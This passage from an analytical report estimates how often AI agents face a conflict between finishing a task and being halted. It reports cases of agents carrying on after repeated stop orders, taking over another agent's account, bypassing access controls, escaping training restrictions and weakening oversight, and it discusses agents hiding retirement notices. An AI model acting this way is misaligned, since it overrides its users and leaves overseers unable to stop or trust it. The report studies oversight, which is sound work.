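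Amazon found leftovers on a much larger scale in a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Sandman*). If a program cancelled its request for a sandbox at the wrong moment, the sandbox could start anyway with nobody using it. At the peak of one stress test, there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than places for agents. The service now cleans up after cancelled requests, and when a command runs out of time, it kills the command and the processes that command started.

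Joshi also counted events in about three weeks of one person's use of Crewroom. The person stopped 40 turns and 320 finished, so about 11% were stopped, close to the 9% for experienced Claude Code users. The harness's main process exited eight times, so in this small sample the person interrupted work more often than crashes did.

### Whether the model learns of the halt

Once the harness dies or stops querying the model, the model has nothing to decide. If only the sandbox dies, the harness keeps running, and the model finds out when its next command returns an error. That error is not an order to stop, and an agent that responds by asking for a new sandbox is probably doing what its owner wants. A sandbox failure often interrupts no command. In runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model's next action.

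A model can also learn of a halt after a restart. By then the halt is over, and restarting the agent has given it permission to continue. Joshi recommends telling the model that the outcome of any unfinished command is unknown, so that it checks before repeating the command. Crewroom did this in all three tests in which Joshi killed it outright.

However, a restart can undo a halt. Joshi warns that a harness may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and resume work that a person had ended. The agent would then be working against that person's wishes, even though it had not disobeyed any instruction.

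Some harnesses send agents instructions not to stop. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), agents worked on research tasks for up to eight hours, and some crashed or declared themselves finished early. The harness relaunched crashed sessions with a message that real work remained and that the agent should stop only when its budget ran out. An operator's order to halt such an agent would contradict those instructions.

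The model gets a choice if the harness writes a warning into its messages while it is working. An operator might forward AWS's two-minute notice so that the agent can leave notes for its successor. The agent could write those notes, or it could rush through the rest of its task, as one model did after a budget warning in experiments by Biyani and colleagues. Forwarding the warning helps protect the work, but unlike a sudden kill, it can create a conflict between finishing the task and being halted.

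A typed order to stop may arrive too late to have this effect. Joshi describes some harnesses that hold new messages until the current turn ends and others that add them at the agent's next step. In the first kind, the model reads "stop" only after it has finished the turn. Crewroom never adds a person's message to a turn that nobody is watching, such as a scheduled job, and starts a new turn instead. A typed order therefore couldn't reach an agent partway through its nightly work, though the Stop button or a kill still could.

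### One nightly job

Suppose an agent starts at 2:00 every morning and spends two hours planning the day for a grid battery. The plan is due at 6:00. The agent runs 365 times a year and works 730 hours, or about 30 days.

The number of interruptions depends heavily on which published rate applies:

| Published rate | How it applies to the nightly job | Interruptions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 4,644 coding-agent jobs interrupted | 365 jobs | 1.9 |
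| 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days on Meta's larger cluster | 30 server-days | 0.2 |
| 5% of Spot servers interrupted before the customer ends them | A new server every night | 18 |
| 5% of Spot servers reclaimed per month | One server's worth of running time for 30 days | 0.05 |
| 10% of jobs preempted on Meta's larger cluster | The job ends before preemption is allowed | 0 |

The two readings of AWS's 5% differ by a factor of 365. The higher one assumes that a server rented for two hours is as likely to be interrupted as the average Spot server, which may run for much longer. In the last row, multiplying 365 jobs by 10% would wrongly give about 36 preemptions a year, because Meta's two-hour rule would prevent all of them.

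We use the first rate, 1.9 interruptions a year, because it is the only one measured on agents. If interruptions happen independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 85%. We also assume that every interruption is an authorised restart of the company's own server, which overstates the number of such restarts because some interruptions would be crashes.

These restarts always interrupt the agent while it has work left, so the first two conditions hold. Suppose the harness writes a warning into the model's messages for one in four restarts. The agent would then be warned in time about roughly 0.47 restarts a year.

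Few of those restarts would make the agent miss the deadline. Suppose the server takes ten minutes to come back and the agent saved nothing, so it has to repeat the full two hours. It can still deliver by 6:00 if the restart begins by 3:50. Only a restart in the last ten minutes of the run, which is one-twelfth of its length, would make the agent late. That would happen about 0.04 times a year.

The agent faces a conflict only if it is also able to keep working. If its login lets it postpone the restart, it faces about 0.04 conflicts a year, or one every 25 years; otherwise it faces none. It would also face none on a reclaimed Spot server, because it can't keep the server. It could move the job to another server, but that wouldn't be a conflict because AWS has not asked it to abandon the job.

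Even with generous assumptions, an agent with an 85% yearly chance of being interrupted has a 4% yearly chance of a conflict. A fleet of 500 such agents would still have about 20 conflicts a year.

The deadline affects the estimate more than anything the model does. If the plan were due at 4:30, a restart after 2:20 would make the agent late, and the estimate would rise tenfold to about 0.4 conflicts a year. But if the agent saved its state every ten minutes, a restart would delay it by at most 20 minutes, including the time the server takes to restart. The agent would then always meet the 4:30 deadline, so the expected number of conflicts would fall to zero even with the same number of restarts.

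## How often AI models and agents are retired or withdrawn

An agent can usually continue with the same model after its server restarts, but it needs a different one if the developer has retired that model. Retirements seldom meet all five conditions for a conflict, but developers publish the dates, which show how often an agent would lose its model and how much warning its operator would get.

### Retirements in 2025 and 2026

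According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, when the company deprecates a model, it sets a retirement date and recommends a replacement. The model works until that date, after which every request fails. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods of six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as its Codex models, and as little as two weeks for previews. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

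The table covers text-generating models that the three developers retired by December 5, 2026, after giving notice in January 2025 or later. It leaves out image, audio and video models and customers' fine-tuned versions. Google's *Gemini deprecations* goes back only to October 2025.

| Models | Number retired | Time from release to retirement | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | Median 14 months (range 12 to 25) | Median 76 days (range 60 to 189) |
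| OpenAI | 35 | Median 18 months (range 13 to 30) | Median 94 days (range 87 to 367) |
| Google, stable | 4 | 2, 5, 15 and 16 months | 103 days for two, none for the other two |
| Google, preview | 9 | Median 6 months (range 3 to 10) | 11 to 33 days for the four with a recorded notice |

The lifetimes for Anthropic and OpenAI cover only models with a full date in their names, 11 from Anthropic and 12 from OpenAI. That date can differ from the release date by a few weeks. OpenAI's September and October shutdowns come from a schedule it published beforehand, and by mid-November none was still on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI's records list one old GPT-4 model twice, with shutdown dates seven months apart, and the table counts it once.

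OpenAI's median is probably too long for coding agents, because most of its Codex models have no date in their names. The company dates GPT-5.1 to November 13, 2025, and shut down that model's Codex variants on July 23, 2026. Unless the variants came out before the main model, they lasted little more than eight months.

Notice periods have become shorter. Anthropic gave six months' notice for the models it deprecated in January 2025, but has given only 60 to 62 days in every notice since December 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum for generally available models.

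Google made the fastest change. Google's release notes show that it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and 56 days later deprecated the model and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on October 13, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows that Google announced the model's deprecation on December 1. Google also postponed one image model's retirement from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

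### How often one agent would lose its model

If an operator adopts each model on its release day and keeps it until retirement, the number of forced replacements per year is 365 divided by the average model lifetime in days. Anthropic's dated models last 478 days on average and OpenAI's last 592, which gives about 0.76 and 0.62 replacements a year. Google's previews last 187 days on average, which gives almost two.

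An operator who adopts each model halfway through its life would face replacements twice as often. But these averages include only models that developers have already retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest possible retirement date in October and was still active in December. Including such models would lengthen the averages and lower the rates.

Many operators replace models before they have to. Anthropic appears to set each model's earliest retirement date one year after release, which would mean it released five Opus models between February and September 2026. An operator who always wanted the newest one would then have switched five times in under eight months. Some operators use a general name such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google pointed to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. Retirement lists don't record either kind of change.

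### What a retirement does to unfinished work

When a retirement is announced in advance, the operator can change one setting between tasks, so the chance that the halt interrupts an agent's work is close to zero.

If the operator forgets to replace a retired model, requests to it start to fail. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make warned customers that workflows using two retired Claude models would fail when they ran. For the agent that plans a battery's day between 2:00 and 4:00 every morning, a model shutdown at a random time of day would have a 1 in 12 chance of interrupting a run. At 0.76 retirements a year, that is about one interrupted run every 16 years, even if the operator forgot every time. The larger problem would be that the job failed every night until someone fixed it. None of these failures would be a conflict, because the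 model would receive no order to stop.

Google's automatic routing prevents the error by sending the next request to the newer model, which receives the same record of the conversation and can continue the task. Nobody has halted the agent's work, just as nobody halts it when a safety classifier switches to a weaker model.

Developers also retire whole agents and the platforms that run them. Google released a general-purpose agent called Antigravity in May 2026, then announced a replacement on September 17 and gave customers 18 days to switch. Customers who ran the agent's tools on their own computers had to adapt their software, because the new version used different tool names and edited files by line instead of rewriting them. Google gave 15 days' notice that it would retire an older version of its Deep Research agent. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that it would close Agent Builder,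 a product for building agents, on November 30. An agent built with it could lose its platform even though the model it used was still available.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Operators had hours of notice instead of months when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the US Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led to the withdrawal. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models, so the company disabled both for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

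Anthropic cut off access later that evening. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), dates from 8:50 p.m. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. He got a reply just before 9:58 and an error at 9:59.

An operator who saw the status notice immediately therefore had a little over an hour, long enough for almost any coding agent to finish its current turn. But the notice described access as already suspended, so operators had no reason to think they had time left.

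Some customers' agents kept working on another model. Notion, which makes workplace software, moved its customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 for almost 19 days, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Amazon's cloud business revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in all regions but left other models running, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

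None of these accounts gives the number of tasks that the cut-off interrupted. Willison's log shows that the calling software received an error that listed Fable 5 as unavailable, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement. If a harness added that error to the conversation and then switched to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 would receive the news of the withdrawal and Fable 5 never would.

A yearly rate based on a single case is also very uncertain. Even if this was the only forced withdrawal at the three companies in the 23 months to early December 2026, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 75 years to nearly three a year.

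### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted its research several times in 2026. These pauses affected models in training and testing, not the agents that customers use for trading, energy or publishing.

In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run and many jobs involving its Astra model stayed on hold after the pause. The company gave safety and alignment work priority for moving to the secured systems.

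The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that it then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use with tools. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. Most of the work was delayed by 11 days or less, but OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

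The published accounts don't say whether models in the middle of a training task received any message. The system that OpenAI announced in November would not require one. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with a central service, called Control Room, whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds after someone or something terminates the job, the software stops producing output for it. An agent might complete another command or two in that time, but it would not have been told about the halt.

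Control Room also blocks all research jobs if the service itself fails, so a log of stopped jobs would contain many interruptions that nobody ordered.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing training or holding back a model as a continuing part of the company's safety process, used whenever it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI will therefore probably halt more research agents this way, though few of those halts are likely to involve a conflict between finishing a task and being halted.

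### How the news could reach an agent

Developers send retirement notices to customers, not to models. Anthropic and OpenAI email customers using the affected model and post the dates online. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces one such email, which is mostly shutdown dates and model names.

These channels are not always consistent. *Has `gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview` been deprecated?* describes an email that Hughes received from Google on October 14 about a shutdown on December 9. He could not find the shutdown on Google's web pages, and the model still worked when he asked about it. An agent that checked only those pages would not have known about the retirement.

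An agent must also recognize that a notice applies to its own model. The email gives a name such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", but the agent may not have its own model's name unless the harness supplies it. In 2026, OpenAI announced retirements or other shutdowns on at least 13 dates by mid-November, and Anthropic's deprecation history lists five dates for the year so far. A company that used everything both developers sell could have received about 18 such emails, few of which would concern any particular agent.

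The news is most likely to come up in office work and software maintenance:

| Task | How the agent meets the news | What it could do to obstruct the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the account owner's email | The developer's notice is in the inbox | Leave it out of the summary |
| Auditing which models a company uses | A usage report lists the model, and the developer's website gives its retirement date | Omit the affected programs |
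| Maintaining code | A ticket asks for the old model's name to be replaced | Skip some of the files |
| Testing a replacement | The agent compares answers from both models | Favour the old model in its report |
| Repairing a failed nightly job | The error names the retired model | Nothing, because the old model is gone |

Some of these tasks follow the developers' own advice. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to migrate a project to the recommended replacement and comparing both models' outputs, speed and cost before switching. Its API also has a field for a model's shutdown date, which an agent could look up. Anthropic lets customers download their usage by model to find programs that need updating.

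Suppose Codex is running on GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI plans to shut down in April 2027, and a developer asks it to move a project from that model to GPT-6 Sol. The agent would complete its task by helping to replace the model it runs on, so finishing the task would not conflict with accepting replacement. If the agent resisted, it would fail the task, so self-preservation would be a more plausible explanation than attachment to the task, though the agent could also simply have made a mistake.

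### How real notices differ from test scenarios

In the message-sorting test by Järviniemi and colleagues, one message is a colleague's recommendation to discontinue the assistant. If the assistant hides it, the chief executive may never consider the idea. By contrast, if an agent hid a developer's retirement notice, the developer would still shut the model down, and the company would be unprepared. At most, the agent could argue for the dedicated capacity that OpenAI sometimes offers customers after a model's shutdown date.

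Real notices also leave more time. An agent that read a 60-day notice during a 45-minute turn could finish its work and many later tasks before its model was retired. The notice would conflict with the agent's task only if the task extended past the retirement date or the agent had a continuing goal that its replacement would not pursue.

The frequency differs even more. Where the setting allowed it, the researchers included a threat of replacement in half of their runs. If an office assistant sorted the account owner's email once a day and ran on a model with the average lifetime of Anthropic's models, it would find the original notice about its own model in about one run out of 480. Staff emails about the switch would make it more common for the assistant to read about its replacement. But if the company had 500 agents on that model and only one read the account owner's email, an agent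 would see an original notice about once per 650 agent-years.

A company's own decision to replace an agent is closer to the test, because the decision may still be open and suppressing a message could affect it. Developers' retirement lists don't include these decisions, so they can't show how often companies make them.

A developer may deliberately tell a model about its retirement in one situation, an interview beforehand. Hong describes Anthropic's use of these interviews in a personal blog post, *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. The model would know that its replacement was coming, but it would have no customer's task to finish and no order to stop working on one.

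## What incident reports and surveys of operators show

Records of trading pauses, stopped jobs and retired models show when a halt happened but not how an agent responded. Incident reports usually describe the response, because people publish them when an agent does something its owner didn't want. In a few reports, the agent carried on after someone told it to stop.

### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a user's email. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to, and it began deleting email without her approval.

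Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and stopped it there.

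Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. In compaction, when a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version and the model continues from that. Presumably the shortened conversation still described the cleanup but not the need to wait for approval.

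Her explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public has no session logs, no full transcript and no analysis from OpenClaw's developers. It also reports that Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive, which may have contributed.

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes another fault in shortened conversations. An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If summaries can gain or lose instructions, one could also lose an order to stop, and the agent would then resume work with no record that anyone had halted it.

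### Whether the agent faced a conflict

The case clearly meets three of the five conditions for a task-versus-halt conflict. The agent had email left to delete, the order came from its owner, and it was able to continue.

It is less clear that obeying would have kept the agent from finishing its task. Yue had asked for suggestions, and the agent could have stopped deleting and still produced a list. But if the harness's compaction had changed the task to clearing out old email, stopping would have left that task unfinished, and the harness would have created the conflict.

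The biggest uncertainty is whether the model received Yue's messages in time. According to Joshi's study, some harnesses hold new messages until the current turn ends. If OpenClaw was holding hers, the model kept deleting because it had not yet received them.

The wording of the messages may also have mattered. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation lists phrases such as "stop" and "that's enough" as ways to interrupt the agent. No message in the screenshot consists only of one of those phrases, so the harness may have treated them as ordinary conversation. This is a guess, and the documentation may describe a different version or setup from Yue's.

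The model may instead have read the orders and carried on. *Scheming in the wild*, which includes the case, describes the agent as "explicitly ignoring" her orders and says it later acknowledged violating her instructions. But the acknowledgement doesn't show that the model saw the orders in time, because it could have recognised the violation by reading the conversation afterwards.

A lost instruction and a slow way to stop the agent therefore explain the public evidence at least as well as a choice by the agent to keep going. A log of what the harness passed to the model, and when, would probably show which explanation is right. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and operators keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools for investigators. It distinguishes faults in the software around a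 model from errors in what the agent notices, understands or decides. The inbox deletion could belong in any of these categories, and public databases usually lack the information needed to tell which.

### Other reports of agents that carried on

*Scheming in the wild* searched posts on X from October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026, for screenshots and shared conversations in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's wishes. The search returned about 3.4 million posts. One model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and another gave each of the remaining 183,420 a score out of 9 for evidence of misconduct. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained.

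Besides Yue's case, the published examples include two in which an agent reportedly ignored an order to stop. In one, a coding agent published malicious packages to npm, a public library of software, and kept acting after its user told it to stop. In the other, a user asked an agent to retrieve a verification code. The agent instead signed up for an email service in the user's name, despite repeated orders to stop.

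In a third example, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord without typing an order to stop. The agent took over another agent's account to keep posting.

| Case | Work left | Authorised | Agent learns in time | Obeying costs the task | Way to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox deletion | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Only if its task had become clearing the inbox | Yes |
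| Malicious packages | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Email service | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unclear, because the user never asked for the sign-up | Yes |
| Discord account | Yes | Yes | Probably learned that it had lost access, but perhaps not why | Yes, if its task was to post | Yes, through the other account |

The Discord case may come closest to a conflict between finishing a task and being halted. The agent looked for another account, so it had probably noticed that its own no longer worked. But it may have mistaken the lost access for a technical fault, much as an agent might ask for a new sandbox when the old one crashes.

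These four cases are a minimum, because the researchers chose their published examples to illustrate different kinds of misconduct, not to list every ignored order. Four out of 698 is therefore not the share of incidents that involve a halt. The evidence also varies in quality. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score the researchers accepted, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. The report about the malicious packages had no transcript.

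### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller and more carefully graded collection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. They come from three sources:

- **METR's own evaluations** supplied 18. METR chose the most interesting from a larger set that included more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating.
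- **Public documents** supplied 24, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Anthropic's reports on its models account for 21 and an OpenAI blog post for three.
- **Companies** shared the other two anonymously.

METR excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct, so these cases differ from the shutdown experiments. It grades each incident on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. A model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

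The scale therefore covers agents that resist being halted, but METR's overview doesn't give the number of incidents in each tier or mention any in which a person ordered the agent to stop. It reports that 25 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and that the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them. METR also thinks that setting up a rogue agent that could survive a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it observed.

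The sources reflect what companies disclose as much as how their agents behave. Anthropic's reports supplied nearly half of the catalogue. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google and Meta also took part in the assessment for which METR began collecting the incidents, but none of the public cases came from their documents. This doesn't mean their agents behaved better. METR warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they didn't report or didn't catch.

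### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from every kind of AI system, and few involve agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reviews the 109 records added to the database from February to April 2026 and classes seven, or about 6%, as failures of agents or other software that carries out work. The largest group, with 22 records, was scams and consumer fraud that used synthetic media.

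None of Atherton's descriptions of the seven failures mentions a person ordering an agent to stop while it worked. Some of these failures were over before anyone could object. In one, Claude Code deleted a company's production systems, and in another, Google's Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive. *Scheming in the wild* describes each deletion as a single action.

The inbox deletion happened on February 23 but is missing from that batch because its record is dated June 18 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). It falls in the next batch, which Atherton puts at 148 records for May to July. Together, the two batches contain 257 records and at least one ignored order to stop. Someone counting at the end of April could have concluded that no such case had happened that year.

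### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. None of the four cases Forlini describes involves an order to stop, and neither does any of the earlier set of six from September in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. These ten are about half of the total, and the other nine may include such orders.

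Several of the agents did overcome other obstacles. One was researching hospital statistics when a government website blocked its request. It got past the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete its task.

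These cases suggest that some agents will break rules to finish a job, which is relevant to how they might respond to a halt. But the website refused the first agent access to data without halting its research, and nobody told the second agent to stop before it spent the money. Counting these cases as halts would confuse breaking a rule with disobeying an order to stop. The same applies to cases of weakened oversight, such as those reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).

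### Cases in trading, energy and publishing

The agents in the seven failures in Atherton's first roundup were working with code, files, databases and cloud systems, not trading or energy dispatch. OpenAI's wallet case involved money, but the agent made an unauthorised payment during a test rather than a share trade.

Two events in publishing come close to a choice between finishing a task and being halted, but neither qualifies. Both involve matplotlib, a widely used charting library. An agent proposed a change to the library, a volunteer maintainer rejected it, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. The rejection resembles an editor's refusal to approve a story, but the agent had no way to add the change without approval. Publishing the post was misconduct, but the maintainer had not ordered the agent to stop writing.

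The news site Ars Technica covered the dispute but later retracted its article because the article presented apparently AI-generated text as direct quotes from the maintainer. The article had already been published, so there was no unfinished story to halt.

The absence of clear cases in the three industries is weak evidence that such cases are rare. A bank that stops a trading agent in the middle of an order has little reason to tell the public, especially if the agent obeyed. Programmers, however, often post screenshots of their agents' mistakes on X.

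### Why these counts don't give a rate

Reported cases are what remains after several steps:

reports = conflicts × share in which the agent doesn't stop × share that someone notices × share that someone publishes

Incident reports leave out the conflicts in which an agent stops when told to. To use invented figures, suppose agents meet 100,000 conflicts in a year and fail to stop in 1% of them. If people notice all 1,000 failures but publish one in 500, the public sees two reports. Now suppose agents meet only 200 conflicts and fail to stop in half of them. If people again notice every failure but publish one in 50, the public still sees two reports, though there were 500 times fewer conflicts. Nobody could tell from a list of incidents which case was real.

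Even with complete reporting, these collections couldn't give a rate, because none provides a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents performed or the number of orders to stop that they received. OpenAI warned, in a statement that ITPro quotes, that its reports shouldn't be taken to reflect how often its models misbehave.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of incidents in *Scheming in the wild* rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing discussion of the subject doesn't fully explain the increase. The researchers suggest that models may have become more prone to misconduct, people may have used agents more, or users may have paid more attention and posted better evidence. If people had given agents five times as much work, the count could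 have risen fivefold with no change in the rate per task.

Companies also choose what to disclose. According to IT-Online, OpenAI prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This policy makes sense if the aim is to help other developers find problems, but it might produce only one report if agents ignored an order to stop in the same way 200 times.

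Even before it adopted this policy, OpenAI did not disclose at least one incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that took over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared. The public learned of it from outside researchers and a Reuters report.

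Some incidents go unnoticed for months. Forlini reports that the four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and that the company didn't know about three of them until August or September. The count for any recent month will therefore probably rise.

News coverage favours unusual stories. The inbox deletion attracted attention partly because Yue's job is to keep AI systems under control. If a shop owner had lost the same emails, the news might not have covered it. Atherton acknowledges that the database captures only a fraction of incidents, and he has been searching news from southeastern Europe for ones it missed.

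The collections overlap, so adding them up would not solve the problem. The inbox deletion appears in *Scheming in the wild*, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, so a total would count it three times. The descriptions also differ. The AI Incident Database says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, says that it deleted hundreds and "ignored" Yue's commands. Anyone classifying incidents by their wording would record a refusal, although the commands may not have reached the model in time.

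### What surveys of operators can add

A survey can cover firms that never publish an incident, as well as agents that stopped when told to. The finance surveys described earlier mostly measure adoption. They don't show how much agents may do without approval, or whether firms can stop them or have had to.

Questions about approval and about the ability to stop an agent would help estimate how likely the agent is to be able to carry on. Only the question about past halts is directly relevant to how often halts happen.

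Survey answers would depend heavily on wording. One claim circulating online is that 60% of organisations can't terminate a misbehaving agent, but it appears without the sample or the question asked. Even if the number is right, "can't terminate" could mean that the firm has no way to end the agent, that nobody is on duty to do it, or that it takes too long. Yue could have answered either way, since she could end her agent at the computer but not from her phone. A firm using Joshi's desktop harness might confidently say it can terminate an agent because the harness has a Stop button, although in three tests the running command finished anyway.

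The survey question "Have you ever had to stop an agent?" is also ambiguous. A software team whose developers interrupt several turns in every hundred might say yes because someone recently stopped an agent over a typo, or no because the team has never had an emergency. A bank's head of compliance might not know that a trader told an agent to stop that morning.

The share of firms that answer yes would also depend on their size. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per year of receiving an emergency halt, independently of the others. A firm with 500 agents then has a 99% chance of at least one halt that year, compared with 1% for a firm with one agent. Nearly all large firms would report having stopped an agent and almost no small firms would, even though the rate per agent was the same.

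Small samples are another problem. Only six firms in the Hong Kong regulator's survey used agents. If all six had said they had never needed to stop one, the share of similar firms that had done so could still be much higher than zero. Even if that share were 39%, a random sample of six would have a 5% chance of including none of those firms.

It would be more useful to ask firms how many agents they ran last month, how many times someone ordered one of those agents to stop before it had finished, and how many times an agent took another step on the task after receiving the order. Firms would have to check their logs to answer, and those that keep none could say so.

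## How the frequency could be measured in production records

A firm can answer detailed questions about halts only if its logs record what happened around each one. Most of this information already passes through the harness, but the firm has to store it, link it to the task and review enough of it.

### What to record at each halt

The operator needs one record for every halt, including halts that the agent obeyed, with enough detail to check the five conditions:

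| Condition | What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Work left | Steps done, steps remaining and the deadline when the halt arrived | Task or order system |
| Authorised | Who or what sent the halt, and their right to do so | Login and signature records |
| Agent learns in time | When the order arrived, and the first request to the model that contained it | Harness log |
| Obeying costs the task | The task's original wording, and how long the halt looked likely to last | Task instructions and a reviewer's label |
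| Way to carry on | The agent's permissions, and whether the harness would have run another tool call | Permission settings |

The record should also include the agent's next few actions, which the firm needs for the conditional rate.

The log has to keep the text of each request to the model, because an order's arrival time doesn't prove that the model received it. Whether the model had received the order was the open question in the inbox deletion. An order counts as delivered if it appears in a request that the model answered while it still had work to do.

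A program can calculate how stopping would affect the task if the task has a deadline and the halt has an end time. Otherwise a reviewer has to read the instructions and judge the effect. The reviewer should see the record only up to the halt. A reviewer who knows that an editor's hold lasted ten minutes may call it harmless even though it looked permanent at the time, and one who knows that the agent kept working may be quicker to call the case a conflict. If two people label the same cases separately, their disagreements will show how much the count depends on judgement.

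### Choosing what to divide by

Lin and colleagues argue that "the denominator defines the question", and use self-driving cars to show what goes wrong without a suitable one. Companies testing these cars in California have had to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when the automated driving ends and a person takes over. These figures don't reliably rank the companies on safety, because a low disengagement rate could mean a better car or an easier route. Each company chose its own roads and conditions, and the older reports left out simulations, private tracks and some driving outside the state.

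Federal crash reports record crashes but not miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash. Lin and colleagues contrast both sources with a study of Waymo's cars, which compared crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The mileage made it possible to calculate a crash rate, although the comparison holds only for similar places and driving conditions.

Stop-button logs resemble the disengagement reports, and lists of agent incidents resemble the crash reports. To calculate an exposure rate, an operator also has to count the turns, tasks and hours without a stop or incident, and record each agent's type of work and permissions.

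Suppose a firm finds 100 conflicts in a million turns, or one in 10,000. If all 100 involved agents that could act without approval, and those agents took only 200,000 of the turns, their rate is one in 2,000. A manager deciding whether to remove an approval step needs this second rate.

Lin and colleagues warn that exposure data may be impossible to recover if nobody collected them from the start. A firm that deletes the logs of uneventful turns to save space would still have its records of halts, but not the total number of turns needed to calculate their frequency.

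### When the count is zero

A small operator may find no conflicts at all, but it can still put an upper limit on the rate. If each case has a chance p of being a conflict, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

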